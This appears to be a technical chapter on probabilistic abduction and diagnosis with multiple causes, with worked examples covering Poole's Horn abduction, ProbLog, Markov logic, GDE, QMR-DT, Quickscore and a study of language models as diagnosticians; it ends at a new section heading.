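Poole's opening example is a chain of three inverters, electronic gates that turn "on" into "off" and "off" into "on". Each gate works with probability 0.95, is shorted with probability 0.03, and is blown with probability 0.02. A shorted gate's output is the same as its input, and a blown gate's output is always off. The input to gate 1 is equally likely to be on or off.

If all three gates work, an input of "off" produces a final output of "on". Suppose the input and the final output are both off. This observation has eight minimal explanations, and the product for each includes the 0.5 probability that the input is off.

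| Gate 1 | Gate 2 | Gate 3 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| shorted | works | works | 0.01354 |
| works | shorted | works | 0.01354 |
| works | works | shorted | 0.01354 |
| any state | any state | blown | 0.01000 |
| blown | works | works | 0.00903 |
| any state | blown | shorted | 0.00030 |
| shorted | shorted | shorted | 0.0000135 |
| blown | shorted | shorted | 0.000009 |

The products add up to 0.05996. Gate 1 is shorted in two of the explanations and can be in any state in two others. Adding the products of the first two to 3% of the products of the second two gives 0.01386, so the probability that gate 1 is shorted is 0.01386/0.05996, or 0.231.

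| What is known | Probability that gate 1 is shorted |
|---|---|
| nothing | 0.03 |
| the output is wrong | 0.231 |
| the output is wrong and gate 3 is blown | 0.03 |
| the output is wrong and gate 3 is shorted | 0.0016 |
| the output is wrong and gate 3 works | 0.375 |

A blown gate 3 turns the output off whatever the other gates do, so the wrong output is no longer evidence about gate 1, and the probability returns to its prior. A shorted gate 3 lowers the probability well below the prior, because if gates 1 and 3 were both shorted and gate 2 worked, the faults would cancel out and the output would be correct. The program contains no rule relating a fault in one gate to a fault in another, and these results all come from summing different rows of the same table.

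Poole's rules also include a variable for time, so a reading at one time can affect a conclusion about another. Suppose the chain gave the wrong output yesterday, and today someone sees only that the output of gate 2 is off. Two working inverters reproduce their input, so without yesterday's reading, the probability that the input to gate 1 is on is only 0.08. Yesterday's reading raises this probability to 0.55, because one of the first two gates may well be faulty.

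This works because the assumption `shorted(G)` has an argument for the gate but not for the time, so a gate that was shorted yesterday is still shorted today. If the modeller had written `shorted(G, T)`, each gate would have a separate chance of failing at every moment, and yesterday's reading would be irrelevant.

### Translating to and from Bayesian networks

Any Bayesian network whose variables each have finitely many values can be turned into a program of this kind. Each variable gets one rule, which combines its parents' values with an extra assumption that stands for an entry in its probability table. The rule for the fire alarm is

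```
alarm(Al) ← fire(Fi) ∧ tampering(Ta) ∧ c_alarm(Al, Fi, Ta)
```

Four declarations accompany it, one for each combination of fire and tampering. The alarm then has four explanations, whose probabilities are the same four products that gave the posteriors in the Bayesian network. Tampering therefore explains away fire exactly as it does in the network. Poole proves that the translation preserves every probability in the network.

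The translation in the other direction works for any program without variables. Each declaration becomes a node without parents, each rule body becomes an "and" node, and each atom with rules becomes an "or" node. Translating the result back gives essentially the original program plus some extra atoms that have no effect.

Poole argues that a language whose assumptions are all independent can still describe dependencies, because a modeller can always invent another assumption to explain them. If fires and tampering tend to happen on the same nights, the modeller can add an arsonist who causes both. Poole does not claim that this approach has no drawbacks, and the number of assumptions can grow very quickly. An effect with ten true-or-false causes needs 1,024 declarations, one for each entry in its Bayesian network table.

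The main advantage of logic is that one rule can cover any number of objects. In another of Poole's examples, a few rules describe a circuit that adds two binary digits and a carry, and a further rule connects such circuits into chains of any length. Suppose a chain of two circuits, with ten gates in total, adds 2 and 3 and gets 1. Only the final carry is wrong. Either of two gates could have caused this by being stuck off, a fault with a prior probability of 0.0005. The posterior probability that each is stuck off is therefore about 0.5, and if a technician finds that one is, the probability for the other falls back to 0.0005.

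The number of causes can also remain open until the program runs. Poole describes an alarm that anyone present might set off. A single rule saying that the alarm sounds if any person sets it off would break the exclusivity condition, because two people might each do it. The program instead goes through a list of the people present and attributes the alarm to the first one who sets it off. If each of three people has a 0.1 chance of doing so, the explanations have probabilities of 0.1, 0.09 and 0.081, which add up to 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271, the noisy-OR result. The same rules would work for thirty people, whereas in an ordinary Bayesian network the modeller would have to add a node for each person.

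### The distribution semantics and ProbLog

Taisuke Sato generalised this idea in 1995 in what he called the distribution semantics, which treats a probabilistic logic program as a probability distribution over ordinary logic programs. ProbLog, a language developed at KU Leuven, is based on it. Fierens, Van den Broeck and colleagues (2015), in *Inference and learning in probabilistic logic programs using weighted Boolean formulas*, use this example, here in the notation of the earlier programs:

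```
calls(X) ← alarm ∧ hears_alarm(X)
alarm ← earthquake
alarm ← burglary
0.7 :: hears_alarm(X) ← person(X)
0.2 :: earthquake
0.1 :: burglary
```

There are two people, John and Mary, so the program has four uncertain facts: the burglary, the earthquake, and whether each person hears the alarm. Including or leaving out each fact gives 16 ordinary programs. Each program's probability is the product of the probabilities of its four choices, and a query's probability is the sum of the probabilities of the programs that entail it. Six programs entail that John calls, and their probabilities add up to 0.196.

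Four of those six include a burglary, with a total probability of 0.07, so John's call raises the probability of a burglary from 0.1 to 0.357. If the radio then reports an earthquake, which always sets off this alarm, the probability returns to 0.1.

ProbLog doesn't require rules with the same head to have exclusive bodies. Both alarm rules can apply at once, and the alarm still sounds only once. In *Probabilistic (logic) programming concepts* (2015), De Raedt and Kimmig point out that probabilistic rules with the same head therefore behave like a noisy-OR. The wet robot takes three lines:

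```
0.3 :: wet ← rain
0.2 :: wet ← coffee
0.1 :: wet
```

Each probability belongs to a hidden fact that determines whether the rule works on that occasion. The hidden facts are independent, so with priors of 0.5 for rain and coffee, the program reproduces the earlier result, in which the coffee lowers the probability of rain from 0.70 to 0.64.

Causes that need each other appear together in the body of one rule. The earlier example of flammable material and an ignition source becomes

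```
0.895 :: smoke ← flammable ∧ ignition
0.05 :: smoke
```

This gives smoke the same probabilities as before, so finding an ignition source again makes flammable material more likely.

### Handling explanations that overlap

The calculation is harder when both alarm rules can apply. Mary's call has two explanations. One is a burglary and Mary hearing the alarm, with probability 0.07, and the other is an earthquake and Mary hearing it, with probability 0.14. These probabilities add up to 0.21, but the correct probability of a call is 0.196, because the sum counts the nights with both a burglary and an earthquake twice.

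The error can be much larger. *Explaining Explanations in Probabilistic Logic Programming* (Vidal, 2024) gives an example in which a person may have covid because of a test result, with probability 0.9, or because of an infected contact, with probability 0.36. Adding these gives 1.26, which is not a probability. The correct figure is 1 − 0.1 × 0.64, or 0.936.

PRISM, Sato's language, avoids the problem by requiring explanations to be mutually exclusive, as Poole's earlier language did. His later language, the independent choice logic, allows explanations to overlap and splits them into mutually exclusive pieces. The ProbLog system built by Fierens and colleagues turns the program into a logical formula and then into an arithmetic circuit.

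For John's call, the system first discards everything irrelevant, including whether Mary hears the alarm. It then translates the two alarm rules into one statement: the alarm sounds if *and only if* there is a burglary or an earthquake. The "only if" comes from the closed-world assumption of logic programming, under which anything that the program doesn't make true is false. The system next rearranges the formula so that the alternatives in every "or" exclude each other and the parts of every "and" have no variables in common. It can then replace "or" with addition and "and" with multiplication:

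[0.1 × (0.2 + 0.8) + 0.9 × 0.2] × 0.7 = 0.196

The first term in the brackets covers burglaries with or without an earthquake, and the second covers earthquakes without a burglary. To include the radio report, the system changes the 0.8 for "no earthquake" to 0, which gives 0.14. Changing the 0.9 for "no burglary" to 0 as well gives 0.014. Dividing 0.014 by 0.14 gives the probability of a burglary, 0.1.

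Compiling the circuit can take exponential time, but evaluating it takes time proportional to its size. Once the circuit is compiled, the system can quickly update the probability of every cause as new evidence arrives. An older version of ProbLog used binary decision diagrams, which are graphs that test one true-or-false variable at a time. The newer circuits performed better in experiments by Fierens and colleagues.

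ProbLog also allows cycles, which Poole's language and PRISM do not. In one program, people start smoking because of stress, with probability 0.2, or because a friend who smokes influences them, with probability 0.3. Suppose two friends would influence each other but neither is stressed, which has a probability of 0.8² × 0.3², or 0.058. A simple "if and only if" translation would allow both to smoke, each because the other does. Logic programming rules out such circular support, so the system has to break the loop before it builds the circuit.

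The circuit gives a probability but not a readable explanation. The most probable explanation of John's call, like the one for the fire alarm, includes an irrelevant detail, in this case that Mary also heard the alarm. The most probable proof includes only the earthquake and John hearing the alarm. Vidal argues that even this list doesn't show a user how the facts led to the call, and proposes displaying the chain of rules as well.

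### Assumptions without priors

Sometimes a modeller wants to include an assumption in a program but has no prior for it. Azzolini, Bellodi and colleagues (2021), in *Abduction with Probabilistic Logic Programming under the Distribution Semantics*, add such assumptions, called abducibles, to a probabilistic logic program, along with constraints that rule out certain combinations. Given an observation, the system looks for the set of abducibles that makes the observation and the constraints most probable together. If several sets tie, it discards any that contains another of the tied sets.

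The main example is the volcanic island of Stromboli, which lies where two geological faults cross. A sudden release of energy occurs with probability 0.7. If it happens and a fault has ruptured, that fault produces an eruption with probability 0.6. Whether each fault has ruptured is an abducible.

| Assumed ruptures | Probability of an eruption |
|---|---|
| neither fault | 0 |
| one fault | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 |
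| both faults | (1 − 0.4²) × 0.7 = 0.588 |

The system chooses both ruptures because, without priors, assuming another rupture carries no penalty. In a program without negation, assuming more abducibles can never lower the probability of the observation. The preference for smaller sets removes only abducibles that don't raise that probability, so accepting one rupture does not count against the other.

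The two ruptures compete as causes of an eruption under the distribution semantics, where the program gives them priors, but not when the modeller declares them abducible. Azzolini and colleagues give them priors of 0.5 and 0.4. After an eruption, the most probable combination is the first rupture alone, at 0.385, compared with 0.359 for both. The probability of the first rupture is 0.744, and it falls to 0.583 if a geologist confirms the second.

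A constraint that rules out both faults having ruptured together restores some competition between them. The system then returns two equally good answers, each with one rupture and a probability of 0.42. The constraint can also be uncertain. If it applies with probability π, the score for both ruptures is 0.588 × (1 − π), so the system switches to a single rupture when π exceeds 0.286. But this switch is all or nothing, unlike explaining away, which changes probabilities by degrees.

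The algorithm builds one decision diagram for the observation and another for violations of the constraints, then combines the first with the negation of the second. It moves the abducibles to the top of the combined diagram, leaving only probabilistic facts below. Each lower node's value is the weighted average of its two branches' values, while each upper node's value is the larger of the two, because the system can choose whether to assume each abducible. As in MAP, the averaging has to come before the search for the best choice.

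Azzolini and colleagues measured the running time on five sets of artificial programs. In one set, programs with up to 12 abducibles and no constraints took less than a second, but the time grew exponentially beyond that number. In another set, the task was to find which connections in a network would make a path between two points most likely. With seven points and 21 possible connections, the search took about 46 seconds without constraints and 18 seconds with them. With eight points, it exceeded the eight-hour limit. Constraints made little difference in most of the other tests. Azzolini and colleagues did not test whether the chosen explanations were correct.

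### Why Markov logic needs an extra clause

Markov logic also defines a single distribution, but it makes the rules themselves uncertain. Each formula has a weight, and the probability of a possible world is proportional to the exponential of the sum of the weights of the formulas it satisfies. A world that breaks a rule is less probable but not impossible, unless the rule's weight is infinite.

Suppose the only formulas are "if it rains, the grass is wet" and "if the sprinkler is on, the grass is wet". If the grass is wet, both rules hold whether or not it rained, because an "if" statement is true whenever its conclusion is true. A world with rain therefore has the same probability as one without. As Kate and Mooney note in *Probabilistic Abduction using Markov Logic Networks* (2009), the system cannot infer the cause from the effect using such rules.

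The rules have the undesirable effect of lowering the probability of rain before anyone looks at the grass. If both rules have infinite weight, five worlds remain possible. The grass is wet in four of them, one for each combination of rain and sprinkler, and dry in the fifth, which has neither. Rain occurs in two of the five, so its probability is 0.4 instead of the 0.5 it would have without the rules. Seeing wet grass merely restores it to 0.5. Learning only that the sprinkler was on also raises it from 0.4 to 0.5, which is the same kind of error that PLN's abduction rule produces with fire and tampering.

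The missing information is that wet grass must have a cause. Suppose we add the clause "if the grass is wet, it rained or the sprinkler was on", with weight w. Given wet grass, the relative weights of the four combinations are exp(w) for both causes, exp(w) for rain alone, exp(w) for the sprinkler alone and 1 for neither. The odds ratio between the causes is

exp(w) × 1 / [exp(w) × exp(w)] = exp(−w)

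Any separate weights on rain and the sprinkler cancel out of the odds ratio, as priors did in the earlier test for explaining away. The two causes compete whenever w is positive. A further clause, "if the grass is wet, it did not rain or the sprinkler was not on", penalises both causes occurring together. With weight v, this clause lowers the odds ratio to exp(−(w + v)).

The table shows the results when rain and the sprinkler have no weights of their own and each added clause has a weight of 2, unless stated otherwise.

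| Clauses added | Odds ratio | Rain, given wet grass | Rain, given also the sprinkler |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| "wet implies rain" and "wet implies sprinkler" | 1 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| "wet implies rain or sprinkler" | 0.135 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| the same, with exclusion | 0.018 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| the same, with infinitely strong exclusion | 0 | 0.47 | 0 |

Reversing each rule separately makes rain likely, but learning about the sprinkler doesn't explain the rain away. Combining the two reversed rules into a single "or" makes the causes compete, because the sprinkler then satisfies the clause without rain. With the exclusion clause, learning about the sprinkler lowers the probability of rain below 0.50. This would suit causes that rarely occur together, but the weather doesn't depend on the sprinkler.

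ProbLog's closed-world assumption has the same effect as the "or" clause. Fierens and colleagues show that a ProbLog program has an exact equivalent in Markov logic once every variable is replaced by particular objects. The "if and only if" formulas receive infinite weight, and a fact with probability p receives weight ln(p) if true and ln(1 − p) if false. In the Markov logic version of their alarm program, the probability of a burglary therefore also falls from 0.357 to 0.1.

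No such translation exists for the general rules with variables. For example, ProbLog can define a path as a single link or a link followed by another path, but Markov logic cannot express this definition for networks of every size.

### Kate and Mooney's experiments

Kate and Mooney wrote a program that adds the missing clauses. It groups rules that have the same conclusion, adds one clause saying that at least one of their bodies must be true, and adds an exclusion clause for every pair of bodies. An effect with ten causes gets one "or" clause and 45 exclusion clauses.

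Rules with variables must be reversed carefully. For example, if a rule is that a person bitten by an infected mosquito gets malaria, the reversed rule must be that *some* infected mosquito bit the patient, not that every infected mosquito did. Another possible cause is a transfusion from an infected donor. If John has malaria and received Mary's blood, the system can infer that Mary was infected, and there is less reason to suppose that a mosquito bit John.

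Kate and Mooney tested the method on short stories where the task is to infer a character's plan. For example, if Bill goes to a liquor store and points a gun at the owner, he is probably robbing it. They used 25 stories for development, 25 for testing, and 107 background rules. This was too little data to learn the weights, so they set them by hand, using 2 for the reversed clauses, −1 to discourage unsupported assumptions, and a practically infinite weight for the exclusion clauses.

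They compared the results with ACCEL, an older logical system that could prefer either the simplest explanation or the one that best connected the events in the story. The scores below are F-measures, which combine the share of a system's conclusions that were correct with the share of the correct conclusions that it found.

| System | Development stories | Test stories |
|---|---|---|
| Markov logic | 91.3 | 79.6 |
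| ACCEL, simplest explanation | 88.3 | 79.4 |
| ACCEL, most coherent explanation | 93.7 | 88.7 |

On the test stories, Markov logic found more of the correct conclusions than ACCEL's simplicity method (81% compared with 72%), but more of its conclusions were wrong. Coherence did best, although Kate and Mooney point out that its designers built it for understanding stories.

The experiment provides little evidence about explaining away by degrees. The exclusion clauses had infinite weights, so two explanations of the same event could never both be true, a weakness shared with the exclusive models discussed earlier. Kate and Mooney also acknowledge that the stories contained little uncertainty and that the right plan was usually clear.

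### Effects that nobody has observed

Adding an unobserved effect to a model should not change the probabilities of its causes. A doctor who adds a new symptom to a diagnostic program, but hasn't yet checked whether the patient has it, should get the same diagnosis as before. In the rain example, the two Markov logic rules violated this principle by lowering the probability of rain from 0.5 to 0.4.

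*How Rules Represent Causal Knowledge* (Rückschloß and Weitkämper, 2026) examines which languages obey the principle that an unobserved effect should not change the probability of its causes. The paper proves that ProbLog obeys it if its programs are stratified, meaning that no atom depends on its own negation through a cycle of rules. LP-MLN, a language that combines logic programs with Markov logic weights, violates it. In the paper's example, a fact p has weight ln 2, which gives it a probability of 2/3. Adding the rule "q if not p", also with weight ln 2, lowers the probability of p to 4/7, although nobody has observed q.

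Programs that aren't stratified can allow more than one outcome even when their rules are certain. Suppose Anna hears the doorbell with probability 2/3 and Kilian with probability 3/4, and whoever hears it answers if the other doesn't. If both hear it, either Anna or Kilian could answer. P-log divides the probability of that case equally between the two outcomes, so the probability that Anna answers is 5/12.

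Now suppose that two children are at the door, and if Anna answers, one of them will eat a chocolate bar. When both adults hear the bell, there are three outcomes: Kilian answers, Anna answers and the first child eats the chocolate, or Anna answers and the second child eats it. Dividing the probability equally among the three raises the overall probability that Anna answers from 5/12 to 1/2, although who eats the chocolate cannot affect who answers the door. Rückschloß and Weitkämper correct this by working in causal order, dividing the probability first between Anna and Kilian, and then dividing Anna's share between the children. This restores 5/12. Their method agrees with the usual one for stratified ProbLog programs.

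*From probability to causality in probabilistic logic programming* (2026) notes that every program without cycles has an associated Bayesian network, and that both give the same results for interventions, such as setting off the alarm by hand.

### Combining rules with neural networks

According to Azzolini and colleagues, one attraction of probabilistic logic programming is that its symbolic rules can be combined with neural networks to form neurosymbolic systems. *A Minimal κ–τ Logic for Risk-Sensitive Abduction* (2026) outlines a neurosymbolic version of a logic that scores both single hypotheses and combinations of them. The logic has separate principles for how plausible a hypothesis is and when to commit to it. The paper's example is a crisis analyst who suspends judgement.

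Other recent work uses abduction without probabilities. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) describes s(CASP), a logic programming system in which a user can declare any assumption abducible. The system then adds two rules, `p ← not neg_p` and `neg_p ← not p`, so that it can consider both the case where the assumption is true and the case where it is false. For a sounding alarm, such rules could produce one explanation with a fire and another with tampering. Without priors, however, the system could not calculate how much discovering tampering should lower belief in a fire.

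A neural network could supply the missing numbers, for example by estimating the probability of a burglary from camera footage. ProbLog could use that estimate in place of the prior of 0.1 and explain the burglary away as before. But the network would have to make its estimate without using the alarm. Otherwise the program would count the alarm twice, and news of an earthquake would remove only the support for a burglary that the program had added.

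## Diagnosis when several causes fit the same symptoms

Suppose a patient may have disease D1, disease D2, or both. Among similar patients, 10% have D1 and 2% have D2, and having one doesn't change the chance of having the other. Fever is a noisy-OR of the two. D1 produces it with probability 0.8, D2 with probability 0.9, and the leak is 0.05. The patient has a fever.

| Diseases | Prior | Chance of fever | Product | Share of total |
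|---|---|---|---|---|
| both | 0.002 | 0.981 | 0.00196 | 0.014 |
| D1 only | 0.098 | 0.81 | 0.07938 | 0.560 |
| D2 only | 0.018 | 0.905 | 0.01629 | 0.115 |
| neither | 0.882 | 0.05 | 0.04410 | 0.311 |

The fever raises the probability of D1 from 0.10 to 0.57 and that of D2 from 0.02 to 0.13. A laboratory test then shows that the patient has D2. Only the "both" and "D2 only" rows remain, so the probability of D1 falls to 0.00196/(0.00196 + 0.01629), or 0.11. This is just above its prior, because fever is slightly more likely with both diseases than with D2 alone.

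The doctor now notices a rash. D1 causes this rash with probability 0.7, D2 never causes it, and the rash's leak probability is 0.01. The rash therefore has probability 0.703 with D1 and 0.01 without it, a likelihood ratio of about 70. The odds of D1 rise from 0.12 to 8.5, a probability of 0.89. The patient probably has both diseases, although D2 alone had seemed to explain the illness.

### When a model allows only one disease

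A model that allows at most one disease cannot produce this answer. Once the test establishes D2, the probability of D1 is 0, and the model can only account for the rash as a coincidence with a probability of 0.01.

The model without the "both" row also fails if the test is inconclusive. Suppose a positive result is 100 times as likely with D2 as without it. Given the fever, the rash and the positive test, the full model gives D1 a probability of 0.92, D2 0.73, and both together 0.66. The model without the "both" row gives D1 0.77 and D2 only 0.22. It treats the rash, which is strong evidence for D1, as evidence against D2, even though the rash has nothing to do with D2.

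This restriction, known as the single-fault assumption, kept computation manageable. Henrion, Breese and Horvitz explain in *Decision Analysis and Expert Systems* that n possible diseases allow 2ⁿ combinations, so a program that considers them all soon becomes unworkable as n grows. Many early programs assumed that each patient had exactly one disease and that findings were independent given that disease. Some did very well. One for acute abdominal pain averaged more than 90% correct diagnoses, compared with 65% to 80% for expert physicians. The assumption presumably reduces accuracy very little when patients nearly always come in with one urgent problem.

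### Diagnosis from correct behaviour

Engineers often know how a machine should behave but not all the ways it can fail. Consistency-based diagnosis needs only a description of correct behaviour. It looks for sets of components where assuming they are broken removes every contradiction between that description and the measurements.

*Diagnosing Multiple Faults* (de Kleer and Williams, 1987) illustrates its method with a circuit in which three multipliers feed two adders. Adder A1 adds the outputs of multipliers M1 and M2, and adder A2 adds those of M2 and M3. With the given inputs, each multiplier should output 6 and each adder 12, but A1 outputs 10. A2 outputs 12, as expected.

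A conflict is a set of components that cannot all be working. Because A1's output is wrong, A1, M1 and M2 form a conflict. A2's output looks correct, but it implies a second conflict. If A1 and M1 work, M2 must have output 4, and if M3 and A2 also work, A2 should output 10. It does not, so A1, A2, M1 and M3 cannot all be working.

A candidate diagnosis must include at least one component from every conflict. The minimal candidates here are A1 alone, M1 alone, A2 with M2, and M2 with M3. Assuming a single fault would leave only A1 and M1, the two components that belong to both conflicts. Raymond Reiter gave a general logical account of this relation between conflicts and diagnoses in the same year.

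De Kleer and Williams's program, the General Diagnostic Engine (GDE), ranks candidates by probability. It starts with the chance that each component fails, here 0.01, and treats failures as independent. It then applies Bayes' rule, giving a measurement probability 1 under a candidate that predicts it and 0 under one that contradicts it. If a candidate makes no prediction, GDE treats all possible values as equally likely.

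| Latest measurement | Leading diagnosis |
|---|---|
| none | no fault (0.951) |
| A1 outputs 10 | A1, M1 or M2 alone (0.323 each) |
| A2 outputs 12 | A1 or M1 alone (0.478 each) |
| M1 outputs 6 | A1 alone (0.942) |
| M2 outputs 4 | M2 with A2, or M2 with M3 |
| M3 outputs 6 | M2 with A2 (0.970) |

The real fault is that M2's output is 2 too low and A2 adds 2 too much, so the errors cancel at A2's output. De Kleer and Williams suggest that diagnosis can stop when a candidate's probability approaches a threshold such as 0.9. In this example, following that rule would mean stopping after measuring M1 and replacing A1, which is not faulty.

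Explaining away also occurs in GDE. After A1 gives a wrong output, the probability that A1 is broken is 0.34, counting combinations of faults. If a technician then finds that M1 is broken, the probability for A1 returns to 0.01, because a broken M1 could account for any output from A1.

The method extends to the patient if we treat the absence of each disease as an assumption. If the patient has a fever, D1, D2 and the other causes of fever cannot all be absent. If the patient has a rash, D1 and the other causes of rash cannot all be absent. Once D2 is established, each minimal candidate combines D2 with either D1 or another cause of the rash.

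### Covering the findings

In the 1980s, James Reggia, Yun Peng and their colleagues developed another approach, called parsimonious covering. Its knowledge base lists the findings that each disease can cause. A set of diseases covers the patient's findings if each finding has at least one possible cause in the set. The program prefers parsimonious covers, which are usually the minimal ones.

Fever alone has two parsimonious covers, D1 and D2, but fever and rash together have only D1. If the positive test for D2 is also a finding, and only D2 can cause it, the only parsimonious cover is D1 and D2 together. The method therefore finds both diseases in this case without using probabilities.

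Peng and Reggia later added probabilities to rank the covers. The relative likelihood of a set of diseases is the product of

- the noisy-OR probability of each finding that is present,
- the chance that each disease in the set fails to cause each of its findings that is absent, and
- the prior odds of each disease in the set.

If the patient has a fever and nobody has checked for a rash, D1 alone scores 0.8 × 0.111, or 0.089. D2 alone scores 0.9 × 0.0204, or 0.018, and the two together score 0.0022. Adding the two scores that include D1 and dividing by the total gives D1 a probability of 0.83, compared with 0.57 in the full model. The probability is higher here because this formula has no leak, so every fever must come from a listed disease.

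A parsimonious diagnosis can be less probable than one that includes more diseases. Suppose two diseases each have a prior of 0.1, or prior odds of 0.111. One causes a cough with probability 0.9 and a headache with probability 0.05, and the other has these probabilities reversed. Either disease covers both findings, so a program that accepts only parsimonious covers rejects the pair. But each disease alone scores 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.111, or 0.005, whereas the pair scores 0.905² × 0.111², or 0.010. The pair is twice as likely as either disease alone because a single disease would have to cause a symptom it rarely causes.

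### QMR-DT and two simpler models

The two-disease example is a tiny version of QMR-DT, a Bayesian network for internal medicine. Its builders converted the disease profiles of INTERNIST-1 and its successor QMR into two layers, diseases above and findings below. *An Empirical Analysis of Likelihood-Weighting Simulation on a Large, Multiply-Connected Belief Network* (2013), a paper from the early 1990s, gives its size as 534 adult diseases, 4,040 findings and 40,740 links. Each finding is a noisy-OR of its possible causes. The diseases are independent before anyone observes a finding, and a patient can have any number of them. The network ranks each disease by its posterior probability, so the user doesn't have to choose a single combination.

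*Diagnosis of Multiple Faults* (Heckerman and Shwe, 2013), a paper from 1993, tested how much this structure matters by comparing the noisy-OR network with two simpler models that used the same probabilities. The simple Bayes model assumes that exactly one disease is present. The multimembership Bayes model allows several diseases but updates the probability of each one separately, as MYCIN's rule for combining evidence does. The patient with the fever shows how the three kinds of model differ. In this example, the one-disease model also allows for a patient with neither disease.

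| Probability of D1 given | Noisy-OR | One disease at most | Each disease separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| fever | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| fever and D2 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.57 |
| fever, D2 and rash | 0.89 | 0 | 0.99 |

Heckerman and Shwe used 20 difficult published cases for their test, in which pathologists had established the correct diagnoses at autopsy. Eleven of the patients had more than one disorder, and one had five. Each case had between 18 and 51 positive findings.

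The noisy-OR model agreed best with the autopsies overall, while the others erred in opposite directions. In one case with four disorders, the noisy-OR model gave five diseases a probability above 0.5. The multimembership model gave 43 of the 50 diseases it ranked highest a probability above 0.5, because in that model, finding that one disease explains a symptom does not make other possible causes less likely. The simple Bayes model put none above 0.5, since its probabilities must add up to 1 across all diseases.

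The noisy-OR model was still far from reliable. In three cases, each with a single disorder, it ranked the true diagnosis 74th, 116th and 212th. The simple Bayes model did better in some of the single-disorder cases, where its main assumption was true. Heckerman and Shwe compared the distributions on graphs and did not calculate an overall accuracy score, so their study is better evidence for the direction of each model's errors than for the size of the noisy-OR model's advantage.

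### Why positive findings are expensive

*A Tractable Inference Algorithm for Diagnosing Multiple Diseases* (Heckerman, 2013; first published in 1989) describes Quickscore, an algorithm that uses a noisy-OR network to avoid testing every combination of 534 diseases, which would be impossible.

Absent findings are easy to handle. As the paw-print example showed, they leave independent causes independent, so the program can deal with each disease in turn. The probability that the patient has no fever is

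0.95 × (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2) × (0.98 + 0.02 × 0.1) = 0.8583

The first factor is the chance that the leak doesn't cause a fever. Each of the others is the chance that one disease is absent or fails to cause one. With 534 diseases, there would be 534 disease factors instead of 2⁵³⁴ combinations.

A positive finding makes the diseases compete, so its probability doesn't break up in this way. Quickscore therefore rewrites positive findings in terms of absent ones. The probability of fever is 1 − 0.8583, or 0.1417, the same total as in the first table. For fever and rash together, the calculation needs four terms:

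P(fever, rash) = 1 − P(no fever) − P(no rash) + P(no fever, no rash)

= 1 − 0.8583 − 0.9207 + 0.8368 = 0.0578

The last term adds back the patients with neither finding, because the two subtractions remove them twice. In general, the program computes a term for every subset of the positive findings, so each new positive finding doubles the number of terms. The running time is proportional to n × m⁻ × 2^(m⁺), where n is the number of diseases, m⁻ the number of negative findings and m⁺ the number of positive ones.

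Nine positive findings require 512 terms, which Quickscore could usually handle in under a minute on a Macintosh II. Only a quarter of the 400 cases in QMR's test library took 15 minutes or less. The largest number of positive findings in a case that Heckerman and Shwe studied was 51, which would need about two quadrillion terms. Heckerman and Shwe used random sampling instead, with 70,000 to 100,000 samples per case. *Variational Probabilistic Inference and the QMR-DT Network* (2011) instead replaces the probabilities of some positive findings with simpler bounds that let the program treat the diseases separately again.

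### Choosing the next test

A good test is one whose result is likely to settle which diagnosis is correct. A common measure of the remaining uncertainty is entropy. If the candidates have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. It is 0 when one candidate is certain and highest when all are equally likely. For each possible test, the program calculates the entropy after each result and averages these values, weighted by the probability of each result. The test's expected information is the current entropy minus this average.

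After the fever is observed, the four combinations of D1 and D2 have an entropy of 1.44 bits. Finding a rash, which has a probability of 0.41, would reduce the entropy to 0.25 bits. Finding no rash would raise it slightly, to 1.51 bits, because D1 would no longer be the leading diagnosis. The average entropy, weighted by these probabilities, is 1.00 bits, so the expected information from looking for a rash is 0.44 bits.

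| Next test | Expected information |
|---|---|
| look for a rash | 0.44 bits |
| test for D2, positive in 90% of patients with D2 and 10% of those without | 0.26 bits |
| perfect test for D2 | 0.55 bits |

GDE chooses measurements this way. After A1 outputs 10, the best measurement is A2's output, because its expected value depends on which of the three leading suspects is faulty. Measuring M3 would reveal little, because its expected value is the same whichever one is faulty. When a chain of gates like the inverters discussed earlier gives a wrong final output and every gate is equally likely to fail, the best place to measure is the middle.

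GDE looks only one measurement ahead, since considering every possible sequence would take too long. It also assumes that every measurement costs the same. Henrion and colleagues describe the choice of a test more broadly, as weighing the benefit of a more accurate diagnosis against the cost of obtaining it. If D2 were deadly but treatable, a doctor might reasonably test for it before looking for a rash, even though that test is less informative.

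### Stopping at the first sufficient cause

Once the laboratory has established D2, which explains the fever, the doctor may stop looking for other diseases, an error known as satisfaction of search. The probability of D1 is now only 0.11, but checking for a rash still has an expected information gain of 0.25 bits. A rash would raise the probability of D1 to 0.89, and its absence would lower it to 0.03. In a model that allows only one disease, the expected gain from the same examination is zero, because establishing D2 rules out D1.

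In *CLIMB* (2026), Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues prove a general version of this point. If a doctor treats diagnoses as mutually exclusive and is nearly certain of one, they can expect little information from any further question. With 49 possible diagnoses and a probability of 0.99 for the most likely one, the expected information from any question is at most 0.14 bits.

In another test, six language models acted as doctors. Each model interviewed simulated patients with one to four conditions, asking up to 20 questions. No model identified the exact set of conditions in more than 10% of interviews. The patient records contained enough information to identify most sets, at least for one of the two sources of cases, where a simple statistical classifier with access to the full records recovered between 79% and 99% of them, depending on the number of conditions.

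One experiment used 195 patients who each had two equally severe diseases. OpenAI's GPT-5.6, since superseded, interviewed each patient twice, with the opening complaints coming from a different disease each time. It identified the disease behind the opening complaints in 65% of interviews, the other disease in 32%, and both in 17%.

Early stopping was only one of the causes. When Kesmen and colleagues made GPT-5.6 keep going until it had asked 20 questions, it still made only 1.3 correct diagnoses on average for patients with two conditions, and most of the diagnoses it added were wrong. Its questions had also been less informative than those of a decision tree designed to reduce uncertainty about the whole set of conditions.

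The diagnoses also seemed to interfere with each other. In a separate set of respiratory cases, GPT-5.6 and a statistical classifier worked from the findings that the decision tree had collected. Adding a second disease lowered GPT-5.6's recovery of the first by 11.3 percentage points, compared with 2.4 for the classifier. With the full record, the drops were 8.3 and 3.6 points, a difference that could be due to chance. Some interference is correct, as D2's effect on D1 shows, so the drop would be an error only to the extent that it exceeds what the evidence justifies. The classifier's drop is a rough estimate of how much is justified.

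### Missing causes and wrong leaks

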